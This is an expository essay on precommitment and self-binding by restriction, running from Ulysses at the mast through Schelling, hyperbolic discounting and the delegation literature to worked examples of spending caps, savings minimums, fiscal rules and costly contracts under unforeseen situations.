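# Binding a Future Self by Restriction, and Why It Fails When Future Situations Are Unforeseen

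## How an agent binds its future self by taking capacities away

Self-binding means acting now to limit what one can do later. For example, a smoker might flush their cigarettes, or a drinker might leave the car at home before a party. Economists and philosophers often call this precommitment. The agent in textbook cases is a person, but firms and governments can also bind themselves. The *past self* is the agent at the time of binding, and the *future self* is the agent, or its successor, at the time of acting.

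An agent often binds its future self by taking away part of that self's *capacity*, which is whatever lets it act well or badly in many situations, including options, money, tools, information, memory, and the power to reason. Such a step is called a *restriction*. In ordinary life more capacity is better than less, so much of the theory explains when a restriction makes sense. The past self has to choose what to remove before it has seen the world in which the future self will act. A restriction can work almost perfectly if the past self knows what is coming and what to do about it, but otherwise it may remove something the future self needs.

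### Ulysses at the mast

The standard example comes from book XII of Homer's *Odyssey*. Circe warns Ulysses (Odysseus in Greek) about the Sirens, whose singing enchants every sailor who hears it and whose beach is heaped with bones. She tells him to stop his companions' ears with wax. If he wants to hear the song himself, the crew should tie him hand and foot to the mast, and if he begs them to let him go, they should add more rope. In his 1980 essay *The intimate contest for self-command*, the economist Thomas Schelling quoted this passage at the start of his discussion of how people manage their own behaviour.

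The ropes work because the story meets several conditions at once. Circe has told Ulysses which danger is coming. The only good act is to keep rowing past, and nothing he could hear from the Sirens would make landing a good idea. The song changes what he wants without changing the facts about the beach. The ropes come off once the ship is out of earshot, so they don't restrict him for the rest of the voyage. The essay *Precommitments* describes his gain as two rewards that otherwise exclude each other, hearing the song and getting home.

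While the ropes hold, though, Ulysses can do almost nothing. This is tolerable only because other people are steering. Suppose he had spotted a reef from the mast that the rowers had missed. They could not hear him, and they had orders to tie him tighter if he pleaded with them, so they would have mistaken his attempts to warn them for the effect of the Sirens' song.

### Two reasons to want fewer options

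An agent's *option set* A is the set of acts open to its future self. The *situation* s is everything about the world at the time of acting that bears on which act is best. (Economists call the option set a "menu" and the situation a "state" or "contingency.") The past self puts value u(a, s) on act a in situation s. If the future self has the same values, it picks the best act available and obtains max u(a, s) over all a in A.

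Now remove some acts, leaving a smaller set B. Every act in B was already in A, so

max u(a, s) over B ≤ max u(a, s) over A, for every s.

Since this holds in each situation, it also holds on average, whatever probabilities the past self assigns to the situations, so a restriction cannot benefit this agent. The two sides are equal only if the restriction leaves a best act available in every situation that has some chance of arising. If the future self is unsure about s, the same proof works with expected values in place of u.

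The proof works only if the future self ranks acts as the past self would and the value of an act does not depend on which other acts were available. People have reason to bind themselves when either condition fails.

The ranking can fail because the future self will want something else. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) defined the problem of self-command as a decision about which a person's preferences at the time of action differ from his earlier ones, so that he would settle it differently if he could do so in advance. He distinguished this from ordinary changes of mood. Someone who books a ski holiday in summer has no wish to ski in summer, but wants next winter's preferences to govern next winter. A traveller who expects to want the late movie normally asks for a hotel room with a television, but a traveller with a self-command problem asks for a room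 without one because he expects to want the movie.

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955–56), the economist Robert Strotz showed how the way people discount delayed rewards can cause such a reversal without enchantment. Suppose an agent values a reward of size R that is D days away at R / (1 + D), and can have either 50 on a certain day or 100 three days later. Ten days before the smaller reward, the 50 is worth 50/11, about 4.5, and the 100 is worth 100/14, about 7.1, so the agent wants to wait. On the day itself, the 50 is worth 50 and the 100 is worth 100/4, or 25, so the agent takes the 50. The two values are equal two days before the smaller reward arrives. The agent has to bind itself before then, because afterwards it no longer wants to.

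An agent that discounts exponentially, so that a reward loses the same percentage of its value with each day of delay, never reverses its preferences this way, because a three-day wait always reduces value by the same factor. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012), in *Don't Let Me Do That!*, a review of computational models of precommitment, note that every other form of discounting produces reversals, and that humans and animals do not discount exponentially when measured. Their own model also predicts that highly impulsive agents have little preference for precommitment when the temptation is close, but the strongest preference of any agents when it is far enough away.

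Schelling was not convinced that discounting explains every case. He remarked that a person who furiously scratches his hives would need a discount rate of 100 percent per hour or per minute to explain his behavior. A man who resolves in December to run three miles every morning may have forgotten how unpleasant it is, rather than being far-sighted. For the theory of binding, the cause probably matters less than the size of the *divergence*, which is the gap between what the future self will choose and what the past self would want chosen in the same situation.

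The other reason for binding is that other people respond to what an agent is unable to do, and it can arise without any divergence. Suppose that if a borrower repays a loan, he gains 30 and the lender gains 10, and if he defaults, he gains 130 and the lender loses 100. Once he has the money, defaulting is better for him, and his past self would agree. The lender can work this out and refuses the loan, so the borrower gets nothing. If he were unable to default, he would get the loan and gain 30. *Precommitments* quotes Schelling's general statement of the point from *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960): "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". The same logic applies to threats, as when a driver in the game of Chicken throws the steering wheel out of the window.

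This strategic kind of restriction works only if the other party knows about it. A borrower who has secretly lost the ability to default is no better off, because the lender will still refuse the loan. A restriction meant only to control one's own behavior, such as putting an alarm clock across the bedroom, works even for someone who lives alone.

The proof also assumes that choosing takes no time or effort, but sometimes it does. *Precommitments* compares two diners with identical values, both opposed to paying factory farms and neither opposed to eating meat as such. Mary investigates the supply chain of each dish and is still deciding when the bill comes. Jane never eats animal products, so she orders at once. In a stronger case, Schelling reports from drug therapists that addicts past the acute stage of withdrawal are relieved to know that no drugs are available. In such cases the mere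 presence of an option is a burden, so an agent may gain a little from losing it. But the main concern about Mary in the essay is that she will argue herself into exceptions, which is again the problem of self-command.

### What a past self can remove

The simplest restriction is to remove options. A person who scratches in his sleep can wear mittens to bed. Schelling had heard of a corporate dining room that took lunch orders by telephone at 9:30, soon after breakfast, and at noon served only what people had ordered.

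Taking away a resource restricts an agent more than blocking a single act, because one resource serves many acts. A shopper who leaves her money at home can't go on a spending binge, but she also can't take a taxi back. In his 1982 lectures, Schelling listed things that people keep out of the house for fear of what they might do with them: liquor, television, sleeping pills, a gun, the car keys, a telephone, the children. Most households would want several of these back within a week.

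Some restrictions control what the future self knows or perceives. A spy cannot reveal names under interrogation if he never learned them. A person with vertigo may put on a blindfold before a friend carries them over a chasm. Restrictions of this kind have a limit that the others don't, because, as Schelling observed, it is hard to hide something from oneself and then forget where it is. The past self therefore mostly has to avoid learning the information in the first place or block the future self's senses.

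An agent can also reduce its future self's power to reason when it expects that self to reason badly. A nervous flyer takes a tranquilliser before boarding. A patient accepts sedation partly because, with a clear head, he might call off the operation halfway through. This is the bluntest of the four restrictions, since people use reasoning in nearly everything they do. A tranquilliser that keeps a flyer calm during turbulence would presumably also make him slower to find the exit in a fire.

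### Neighbouring ways of binding

Schelling (1984), in *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice*, gave a long list of tactics that mixes restrictions with other kinds of devices. One can throw the car keys into the darkness, let somebody else hold them, order lunch in advance, or arrange a fine. The difference between these tactics matters little to a person who only wants to stop smoking, but it matters a great deal once something unexpected happens, because it affects whether the future self can still take the action it needs.

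A penalty leaves the act available but makes the agent pay for it. In Schelling's example, a smoker commits to paying $100 to a political candidate he despises for any cigarette he smokes without giving twenty-four hours' notice. Kurth-Nelson and Redish mention stickk.com, a website that charges users' credit cards when they miss goals they have set. The future self can still break the rule and pay the penalty if the reason is good enough.

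Changing the future self's aims takes away none of its capacities. A person who no longer wants to drink still has alcohol in the cupboard but chooses not to drink it. Schelling explicitly set aside inner strength, moral fibre and religious conversion as a separate subject.

It is harder to say whether a promise takes a capacity away. Bagchi (2018), in *Contract & the Problem of Fickle People*, writes that promise and contract reduce the choices available later, so that someone who has promised to pick up a friend can no longer spend the afternoon reading, even if reading turns out to be the better use of it. But the promise only creates an obligation, and the promiser is still able to stay and read. The person who received the promise can also release the promiser. Schelling thought this power of release explained why the law enforces promises to others and ignores vows, since a person who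 could contract with himself could release himself whenever he liked.

Delegation moves the decision to someone else. A friend who holds a drinker's car keys can judge the situation and return them in an emergency, such as a house fire, but a persuasive drinker could also talk the friend into handing them over. Ulysses delegated too, but his men had wax in their ears and instructions to disregard him, so they could use very little judgement.

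In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the political theorist Jon Elster defined binding oneself as carrying out a decision at one time in order to make a certain later decision more likely, by setting up some causal process in the external world. Merely resolving to be strong does not qualify, and neither does a step that only adds options. In the "Preface and Acknowledgments" to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster explains that his new analysis separates the reasons for precommitment from the devices. Anger can be either a reason or a device, since people bind themselves against getting angry and also commit themselves to anger to get their way.

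Elster had also come to see constitutions as less a matter of self-binding than he once had. The historian Jens Arup Seip had told him, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster found this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view, and pointed out that Ulysses not only had himself tied up but also stopped the ears of his rowers. An agent that restricts its successor is partly binding itself and partly binding someone else.

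### When a restriction does what the past self wants

Under Elster's 1979 definition, the past self aims at a particular later decision, so it must already know what that decision is. How much it must know depends on how it restricts its future self.

A *narrow restriction* removes only a particular act in a particular, described situation. Schelling invented a pure case in which a man suffers severe pain for five minutes, then for 25 more unless he presses a button. If he presses it, the pain returns the next day, and this repeats daily until he endures the full half hour once. A friend who disconnects the button removes one act in a situation they both fully understand. A *general restriction* removes a capacity in all situations, including those the past self never described or thought of. For example, removing the telephone from a house prevents anyone there from using it to call a bookmaker,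 but also from using it to call an ambulance.

Most real restrictions are somewhere in the middle, and they often use a time limit instead of a description of the situations they cover. The mittens come off in the morning, and the person who threw their keys into the dark finds them at dawn, when they are sober.

A restriction that depends on a description can be evaded by meeting the description in unintended ways. Schelling once allowed himself tobacco only after the evening meal. The rule worked well in ordinary weeks, but it led to tortured reasoning on Thanksgiving afternoon and on westbound flights across the Atlantic, which prolonged the afternoon. He also ate many token sandwiches before driving home from the ski slopes. This was a rule and not a restriction, but a lock on the tobacco tin that opened only after "the evening meal" would have had the same trouble. He concluded that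 zero is easier to enforce than a flexible ration. That is a reason to prefer general restrictions, but they do more harm when the future self has an unexpected good use for the capacity they removed.

A future self that struggles against its bonds may be under the Sirens' spell, or it may have learned something. Schelling put the question from the side of a friend who has promised to ignore later pleas: how does the friend tell "whether this is the moment of truth or the moment of derangement"? A rope holds equally well in both. So the past self has to have got the matter right beforehand, and that takes three things:

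1. It foresees the situation in which the future self will act.
2. It knows which act is good in that situation.
3. It can remove the bad acts without removing the good ones.

To bind its future self well by restriction, an agent must foresee the situation, know which of its selves will be right, and have a restriction that blocks only the wrong action. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. The sailors who died on the Sirens' beach presumably had rope and would have used it if anyone had warned them. As a boy, Schelling dreamed of Antarctica and went to bed with one blanket too few to toughen himself. He foresaw the cold, and removing the blanket had the effect he intended, but decades later he still could not say whether the warm boy at bedtime or the cold boy at midnight had been right. A host who throws his car keys into the dark may know that he will be drunk by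 ten, that he must not drive then, and that a sober guest might need the car to get someone to hospital. But he has only one set of keys, so throwing them away prevents both trips.

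## How much to restrict when every possible situation is known

Circe told Ulysses exactly which danger lay ahead. Most past selves know less, but they may still know a good deal. Someone planning next month's budget can list what might happen (the boiler breaks, the car fails its inspection, nothing goes wrong) and say how much he should spend in each case. Only his future self will know which case has come up, but that self will also want to spend more than it should.

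If someone else could also see the situation, the past self could write a *policy*, a rule that assigns an act to each situation, and ask that person to enforce it. This fails when only the future self sees the situation, because it can misreport what it sees. The past self can then only choose the option set and let the future self pick from it. Economists study this as the *delegation problem*, in which an uninformed principal decides which choices to leave to an informed but biased agent. A larger option set lets the agent use more of what it knows but also gives it more room to follow its bias.

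### A spending limit, worked out

Let t be the right amount to spend next month, in thousands of pounds, and suppose it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to W. The past self wants to spend t. The future self sees t and chooses to spend t + b, so b is the divergence. The past self's loss is the square of the difference between the amount spent and t, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

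If the past self leaves every option open, the future self is off by b in every situation, so the loss is b². If the past self allows only one act, the best choice is the middle of the range, W/2, and the average squared distance from t is W²/12. Allowing one act beats full freedom only when W is less than about 3.5 times b, that is, when the situations differ little compared with the divergence.

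A cap is less drastic. Suppose the past self forbids any spending above m. The future self spends t + b when it can and m otherwise. The loss is b² in situations below m − b, where the cap makes no difference, and (m − t)² in situations above that. Averaging over the whole range gives

loss = [b²(m − b) + (b³ + (W − m)³)/3] / W.

This is smallest where (W − m)² = b², so the best cap is W − b, as long as W is at least 2b. If W is smaller, the past self does best with a single act. With the best cap, the loss is b² − 4b³/(3W). Suppose b = 0.2 and W = 1, so that the future self overspends by £200 and the right amount is between nothing and £1,000. The loss is then 0.040 with freedom, 0.083 with a single fixed act, and 0.029 with a cap of £800.

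A cap of £800 matters only when t is above £600, because below that the future self would spend less than £800 anyway. When t is £800, the cap makes the future self spend the right amount. When t is £1,000, it spends £200 too little, which is as bad as the £200 too much it would have spent without the cap. The cap makes no situation worse, and it reduces the average loss between £600 and £1,000 from b² to b²/3.

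A cap of £1,000 would achieve exactly half of the best cap's gain with no downside for the past self, because it would remove only amounts that are too high in every possible situation. The other half comes from lowering the cap to the point where underspending in the most expensive months starts to outweigh the overspending prevented in slightly cheaper ones.

The gain shrinks as the range of situations grows. The table keeps b at 0.2.

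| W | Loss from full freedom | Loss from one fixed act | Loss from the best cap | Share of freedom's loss that the cap removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.040 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 67% |
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.083 | 0.029 | 27% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.333 | 0.035 | 13% |
| 10 | 0.040 | 8.333 | 0.039 | under 3% |

The share in the last column is 4b/(3W). It falls as W grows because the cap helps only in the top 2b of the range of situations. Everywhere else the future self overspends by b, as it would with no cap. The loss from a fixed act grows with the square of W. So a past self that faces a wide range of situations can barely improve on freedom with a cap, and can do a lot of damage by fixing one act, even though it has listed every situation correctly and knows the right act in each.

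The past self also has to get the numbers right. Suppose it believes that its future self overspends by £400 when the true figure, b, is £200. It sets the cap at £600, and the loss is 0.040, the same as with no cap. A cap also gains it nothing if it has b right but believes the range ends at £1,000 when it ends at £1,200. A cap that is too loose does much less harm. If the past self believes b is only £100, it sets the cap at £900 and loses 0.031, compared with 0.029 under the best cap. A past self that is unsure of its figures therefore has some reason to set a looser cap than its best guess suggests.

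### When a plain limit is the best restriction

A more complex restriction than a cap, such as forbidding certain amounts in the middle of the range, wouldn't help the past self in this example. According to *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023), Bengt Holmström proved in 1977 that with an even spread of situations, squared losses and a constant divergence, the best option set is an interval, with no gaps.

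Suppose the past self removes every act within a distance g of some point. A future self whose favourite act lies in this gap moves to the nearer edge, a shift of d, which is positive for a move up and negative for a move down. The past self's loss changes from b² to (b + d)² = b² + 2bd + d². With an even spread, as many future selves move up as down, so the middle term averages to zero. The last term averages to g²/3, so the past self's average loss over the gap rises by that amount. The gap makes the future self less accurate without reducing its average spending.

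This changes if low amounts are much more common than high ones. Then more future selves move down than up, which is what the past self wants. If f is the density of situations at the gap and f′ is its slope, a small gap changes the average loss among the future selves it affects by (g²/3)(1 + b·f′/f). The gap helps only if this change is negative, which requires f′/f to be below −1/b. Ball and Gao give the same threshold for the constant-divergence case, where an interval is best if f′/f stays above −1/b everywhere. This means the density must not fall by more than a factor of about 2.7 over a distance equal to the divergence. Many distributions meet this condition when b is small.

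Their general rule is to set the cap at the act the past self would choose if it knew only that the cap would bind. In the worked example, the cap binds when t is between W − 2b and W, and the best single act for that range is its midpoint, W − b.

Ball and Gao summarise how later economists loosened Holmström's assumptions. Melumad and Shibano (1991) let the divergence vary linearly with the situation. An interval is still best if the divergence isn't very sensitive to the situation, but if it is sensitive enough, the past self should offer only two acts. Martimort and Semenov (2006) kept the divergence constant and found a condition on uneven distributions under which an interval is still best. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) allowed general distributions and a divergence that varies continuously with the situation. It derived necessary and sufficient conditions for an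 interval to be best, and showed that they hold when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004), an earlier paper on repeated delegation, had already found that with a small constant divergence, a simple threshold is best for almost all distributions. Amador and Bagwell (2013) also dropped the assumption of squared losses, and gave separate necessary and sufficient conditions for an interval to be best.

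A plain limit is usually the right kind of restriction when the divergence is small, but that is also when a limit achieves least. In the worked example, halving b halves the share of the loss that the best cap removes.

These results apply when situations vary continuously. When there are only a few situations and they are far apart, a restriction can work perfectly. Suppose that t can only be £0, £500 or £1,000, and the past self makes only these three amounts available. A future self that should spend £500 wants to spend £700, but it chooses £500 because that is closer to £700 than £1,000 is. It also chooses correctly in the other two situations, so the loss is zero. This works whenever neighbouring situations are more than 2b apart. It fails with four evenly spaced situations over the same range, because a future self that should spend £333 wants to spend £533, which is closer to £667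 than to £333.

Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, worked out the best option sets for any finite list of situations. They found that these sets have a different structure from Holmström's but converge to his as the number of situations tends to infinity. Adding situations can therefore weaken a restriction. A short menu of exactly right acts stops working if the new situations fall between the old ones, and if they widen the range, the cap that replaces the menu covers a smaller share of the range.

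Nearly all of these results are about a single quantity, such as how much to spend or how long to stay. Kleiner, who studies delegation over several dimensions, notes that the literature has mainly assumed that the act and the situation each vary along a single dimension. Many of the restrictions in the previous section don't fit this assumption. Throwing away the car keys prevents every drive, good or bad, and there is no obvious scale on which the bad drives all lie at one end.

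### Future selves that have to find things out

So far the future self has known the situation without effort. If finding out takes effort, the option set also affects how hard it tries, because a future self that may only do one thing has no reason to find out what the situation is.

Ball and Gao analyse an agent that starts out ignorant of the situation and chooses how much effort to put into learning it. When the divergence is small, the best option set has a cap and a gap around the act that the agent would choose if it knew nothing. The gap removes the safe middle option, which makes staying ignorant worse for the agent and gives it more reason to investigate.

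This effect can be strong even when the present and future selves agree about the act itself. Suppose b = 0 and W = 1. A future self that knows nothing chooses 0.5 and loses 0.083 on average, while one that knows t loses nothing, so learning is worth 0.083. If all acts between 0.3 and 0.7 are removed, the ignorant future self has to choose 0.3 or 0.7 and loses 0.123 on average. The informed one sometimes has to choose an edge of the gap, but it loses only 0.005 on average. Learning is now worth 0.118, about 40% more. Dezső Szalay studied an unbiased agent of this kind in 2005.

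This is consistent with the proof in the previous section that a restriction can't benefit an agent whose future self shares its values, because the two selves here disagree about the effort of finding out. The future self has to make that effort, and the past self doesn't count it. For example, a person might promise to research a purchase properly and then simply buy the option in the middle of the price range.

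Ball and Gao show that for a range of effort costs, the principal prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one. When the biased agent is uninformed, its favourite act differs slightly from the principal's best guess, so the principal can place the gap where it hurts the agent more than the principal.

Leaving gaps in the option set requires detailed knowledge of the future self, though. If the future self's favourite act is missing, it has to pick a neighbouring one, and the past self needs to know which. In their slides *Robust Delegation*, Alonso, Gan and Hu (2025) evaluate option sets more cautiously, by the worst act that the agent might choose in each situation. By this standard, filling the gaps in an option set never makes it worse. So if the past self can't predict its future self's second choices, it can set only plain limits and lose nothing by this pessimistic measure.

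### A saver with private needs

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2005), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, apply the reasoning of the delegation models, which are about managers and regulators, to a person who is tempted to spend too much. They noticed that existing models of temptation led to the extreme conclusion that the saver should fix an entire plan of consumption in advance and leave no later choices. This follows only because nothing new ever happens in those models. They therefore added a *taste shock*, θ, which measures how valuable spending is now compared with later. An illness or a broken boiler, for example, could make θ high.

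The saver has a total of y to divide between spending c now and keeping k for later. The past self wants to maximise the expected value of

θU(c) + V(k),

where U and V give the value of spending in each period. The future self, once it has seen θ, maximises

θU(c) + βV(k),

where β is at most 1. The gap between β and 1 is the strength of the temptation. The two selves agree completely about θ. They disagree only about how much the later period counts.

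Dividing the future self's formula by β gives (θ/β)U(c) + V(k), which ranks the options in the same order. So a future self with need θ behaves exactly like a past self with need θ/β. With β = 0.8, it treats every need as 25% greater than it is. The gap between the two selves is proportional to the need here, whereas it was constant in the worked example.

The saver has a problem only because the taste shock θ is private. If an outsider could verify θ, the saver could sign a contract that fixed the right amount of spending for every value of θ, and temptation would do no harm. If the outsider can't verify it, the contract has to rely on the future self's report, and the future self will report whichever need gets it the combination of c and k it likes best. A contract that assigns a combination to each report therefore just gives the future self a set of combinations to choose from, so the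 saver still has to choose an option set for a biased agent. For cases where checking is possible but costly, Halac and Yared find in *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification* that if checking costs little enough, the best arrangement is a limit with an escape clause, under which the agent can request a check and then take the efficient act.

Amador and colleagues also rule out insurance, so the saver can't arrange to have more money in total when the need is great. They do this to isolate the effect of removing options, and they describe it as a limitation of the model.

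### Why the saver should always set a minimum

Their main finding is that the best option set always includes a minimum level of saving that binds in some situations. To see why, suppose that θ is evenly spread between 0.5 and 1.5, that β is 0.8, that the saver has 100, and that U and V are both logarithms. The past self would like to spend 100θ/(1 + θ), and the future self wants to spend 100θ/(0.8 + θ). When need is average, at θ = 1, the past self would like to spend 50 and the future self wants to spend 55.6. When need is greatest, at θ = 1.5, these amounts are 60 and 65.2.

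A future self whose need is 1.3 behaves like a past self whose need is 1.3/0.8, or about 1.6, which is greater than any possible need. It therefore spends more than the past self would want in any situation. The same is true for every need above 1.2. The past self has no use for the options that only these future selves would take, so it loses nothing by removing them. Amador and colleagues say informally that these future selves, unlike those with smaller needs, can't "make a case" for what they want.

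As in the worked example, it is better to restrict somewhat further. The best limit starts at the need θ* for which θ*/β equals the average of all needs from θ* upwards. Here θ* is 1, because 1/0.8 is 1.25, which is also the average of the needs between 1 and 1.5. The future self must save at least 44.4, so it can spend up to 55.6. This minimum binds in half of all situations, and in each of them the future self spends exactly 55.6. A stronger temptation requires a higher minimum. The saver can impose the minimum without a contract by putting 44.4 into an account that it can't open until the later period, provided that this account pays the same return as an ordinary one.

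This result requires that needs have an upper bound, and the answer can change completely if they don't. Amador and colleagues discuss needs that follow a Pareto distribution, in which very large values are rare but never impossible. The lower the parameter α, the more common large values are. The average of all needs above any level x is x·α/(α − 1). With β = 0.8, the future self at x acts as if its need were 1.25x. If α is 6, the average of the greater needs is only 1.2x. The future self then overspends even compared with that average, wherever the past self sets the limit, so the past self should allow no choice at all. If α is 4, the average is 1.33x. Any limit, however high, would then bind mainly when the need is great, so the past self should set none. The answer switches at α = 5. To tell whether to allow no choice or set no limit, a past self would have to know how common extreme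 needs are, and those are probably the needs it has the least experience of.

### When a minimum is the whole answer

A minimum is always part of the best option set when needs are bounded, but something else may be useful as well. Amador and colleagues give an exact condition for when it isn't. Let F(θ) be the probability that the need is θ or less, and f(θ) its density. A plain minimum is the whole answer if and only if

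F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ)

never falls as θ rises, up to the point where the minimum starts to bind. When the density is smooth, this means that θf′/f must be at least −(2 − β)/(1 − β). For β = 0.8 the bound is −6, so a need that is 1% greater may be up to about 6% less common. For β = 0.5 the bound is −3. Any density that never falls meets the condition, and so do the log-normal, the exponential and several other standard distributions for some values of their parameters. As β approaches 1, nearly every distribution meets it.

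The condition plays the same role as the limit on f′/f in the delegation model. If the density falls too steeply over some range of needs, the saver can do better by removing the corresponding range of options. Future selves that would have chosen one of the removed options must then choose an option at either edge of the gap. When the smaller needs in that range are much more common, most of these selves move to the edge with more saving, and the past self gains.

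In principle, someone who already knew U, V and β could check the condition by observing how people save when nothing restricts them. This works if θ stands for something that happens to people, such as a medical bill. If θ also reflects how strongly the past self cares about different outcomes, one would have to ask the past self to learn the distribution of θ, which is harder.

The result applies to more than saving. Amador and colleagues point out that only the disagreement matters, not its source. A society might cap the spending of a government that overvalues public services, or a parent might set a minimum amount of schooling for a child who overvalues leisure, and the same condition determines whether a plain limit is enough. With small changes, the result also applies to a saver who can resist temptation but finds it tiring. Having fewer options helps this saver even when they would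 have resisted, because they no longer have to make the effort.

### Penalties that waste money

The saver can also make some options worse without removing them, using a fine paid to nobody in particular or a rule that destroys part of his wealth when he makes certain choices. Economists call this *money burning*. It looks like a bad idea for someone binding only himself, since he bears the whole loss.

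With just two possible needs, the model of Amador and colleagues doesn't require it. Suppose the need is either 0.5 or 1.5, β is 0.6, and the saver again has 100. The past self would like to spend 33.3 if the need is low and 60 if it is high, and it can offer only these two amounts. With the low need, the future self would like to spend about 45, but it prefers 33.3 to 60, so it chooses the amount the past self intended. In this example, this works as long as β is above about 0.58. For lower values, the past self has to allow more spending than it would like so that the future self still chooses a different amount for each need. When β is below 0.33, the ratio of the low need to the high one, the past self does best to offer one amount for both.

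If there is also a third need of 0.7, between the other two, that hardly ever occurs, the past self would like to spend 41.2 when it does, but the future self would choose 60. The past self could add an option to spend 56.3 and save the rest, but then the future self with the low need would take it too. The past self can prevent this by burning 0.6 of the savings in the new option, so that spending 56.3 now leaves only 43.1 for later. The future self with the low need then has no reason to switch from 33.3, and the future self with the middle need loses nothing by spending 56.3 instead of 60. The past self accepts this small waste in a rare situation because it prevents a larger amount of overspending there. A supplement to *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), the journal version of the paper, contains another case in which money burning is best when the middle need is neither very rare nor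 very common.

Penalties may also be useful more often than the original analysis suggests. Amador and colleagues rule out waste in the case of two needs by showing that any wasteful option meant for the high need can be improved. They move some of its money from later to now, in such a way that the future self with the low need still doesn't want it. This is possible only if some money is left for later. Ambrus and Egorov (2012), in *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties*, point out that the analysis assumes the saver withdraws something in each period in every situation. They show that for any utility function that fits the framework, there is a range of parameter values for which the best contract breaks this assumption and burns money in some situations. Early-withdrawal penalties on savings accounts seem to work this way, since a depositor in urgent need can empty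 the account but forfeits part of the balance. Because such cases occur over a range of parameter values, they aren't mere coincidences, but the result doesn't establish how many real savers are in one.

The past self has to set the size of such a penalty in advance, so it must know how often each need will arise and how strongly each future self will be tempted.

### Rules that have to last

Most agents that bind themselves have to do so more than once. In an earlier version of their paper, Amador and colleagues extended their results to any finite number of periods, assuming that the taste shocks are independent, so knowing this year's need doesn't help predict next year's. The saver then only needs to set a minimum for each period. It would be willing to set the same minimum again if it could reconsider at the start of each period, before learning its need.

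Spending needs often persist, though. A country at war this year will probably still be at war next year. Halac and Yared (2014), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks*, model a government that borrows and spends every year and privately observes whether the need is high or low. Before it observes the need, it weighs the present and the future properly. Afterwards, it discounts the whole future by an extra factor β, so it wants to overspend.

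When needs persist from year to year, a rule can also punish a government for spending heavily this year by giving it too much freedom next year. Suppose a lax rule next year will do harm worth 10 if the need is low, because the government will overspend badly, and harm worth 2 if the need is high. If high and low needs are equally likely next year whatever this year's need is, the expected harm is always 6. The threat is then pointless, because it harms an honest government as much as a dishonest one. But if there is a 90% chance that next year's need will be the same as this year's, a government whose need is really low expects harm of 9.2, and one whose need is really high expects only 2.8. The threat now mainly deters governments that would exaggerate their needs. Halac and Yared note the irony that a government restrains itself now because it may face no discipline later.

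The best rule therefore depends on the whole history of needs. A run of high needs gradually erodes discipline, and a single low need restores it. During a run of high needs, the rule alternates between larger and smaller distortions, because a smaller threat about next year is enough to restrain a government that expects a very lax rule this year.

This rule is harder to keep than the saver's minimum. At the start of each year, before it learns its need, the government weighs the future properly and can see that the lax rule it now faces is harmful. The threat of that rule has already had its effect, so the government would like to cancel it and adopt a stricter one. But if it could, nobody would have taken the threat seriously last year. The past self must therefore bind its later selves when they are clear-headed as well as when they are tempted. If it can't, the best it can do is what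 Halac and Yared call the sequentially optimal rule, a debt limit that depends only on the current debt and last year's need.

Halac and Yared also examine the long-run results for a government that discounts the future at the market rate of interest. Under the debt limit, the government keeps accumulating assets forever as insurance against high needs, just as it would if it were not tempted to overspend. Under the rule that is best judged from the start, the lax years that make the threats credible can lead the government to borrow as much as it could ever repay, leaving it impoverished.

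## When the possible situations cannot be listed

The spending cap and the saver's minimum both start from a complete list of situations and their probabilities. Few past selves have such a list. There may be too many situations to write down, although the past self could describe any one of them if asked. Or the past self may never have thought of some of them.

*Decision Flexibility* (Chávez and Shachter, 2013) uses two imaginary advisers to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. "Small world" uncertainty concerns variables the agent has already defined. A clairvoyant, who answers any clear factual question but volunteers nothing, could resolve it by telling the agent, for example, whether the next coin will land heads. "Large world" uncertainty concerns things the agent has never put into words. To resolve it, the agent would need a psychic, whom it could ask whether anything strange will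 happen on the next flip. The psychic might reply that the agent's opponent will have a heart attack while the coin is in the air.

A past self might list twenty features of the world. It would then have small-world uncertainty about every combination of those features, no matter how many combinations there are, but large-world uncertainty about a twenty-first feature that it left out.

### Too many situations to write down

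Suppose what the future self should do depends on twenty yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is drunk, whether anyone is hurt, and whether the telephone works. Each question doubles the number of possible situations, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. A past self that spent one minute on each, without a break, would need about two years.

A policy that depends on only five of the features sorts these situations into 32 groups and assigns one act to each group. Every group contains 2¹⁵, or 32,768, situations that differ in the other fifteen features. If the assigned act is right for 90% of a group, it is still wrong for more than 3,000 situations.

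Most of those situations hardly ever happen, so a short list can often cover most days. Suppose each of the twenty features has a 1% chance of being unusual on a given day, independently of the others. Then at most one feature is unusual on 98.3% of days. The past self could cover all those days with 21 entries, one for the normal day and one for each feature being unusual by itself. But this kind of list covers fewer days as the number of features grows. With a hundred features, it has 101 entries and covers only 74% of days. Problems also tend to occur together, since a storm that cuts the telephone line may also block the road.

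A past self can also write fewer instructions if each act depends on only one feature of the situation. Battigalli and Maggi (2008), in *Costly contracting in a long-term relationship*, imagine an airport guard who should check a passenger's passport only if the passenger has a moustache, and search the bag only if the bag is red. Twenty such pairs of features and acts need twenty clauses. If the instructions could not refer to individual features, they would need a separate entry for each of the 1,048,576 possible combinations of features.

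The twenty clauses are enough because each act depends on one feature. Whether a drinker should have his car keys back depends on several: how drunk he is, how badly someone is hurt, and how soon an ambulance can come. In the worst case, the right answer follows no pattern, and the past self has to record a separate yes or no for every situation. Even in its most compact form, that record would take up as much space as about 131,000 characters of ordinary text. Almost all conceivable policies need a record about that long, because there are far more policies than short texts. The policies people want are presumably much more orderly, because otherwise nobody could follow them.

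### Paying for detail

In *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts* (2002), Battigalli and Maggi asked what the best contract looks like when describing situations and obligations is costly. They found that it may be incomplete in two ways. It is *rigid* where someone's obligations don't vary enough with the situation, and it leaves *discretion* where it doesn't describe those obligations in enough detail.

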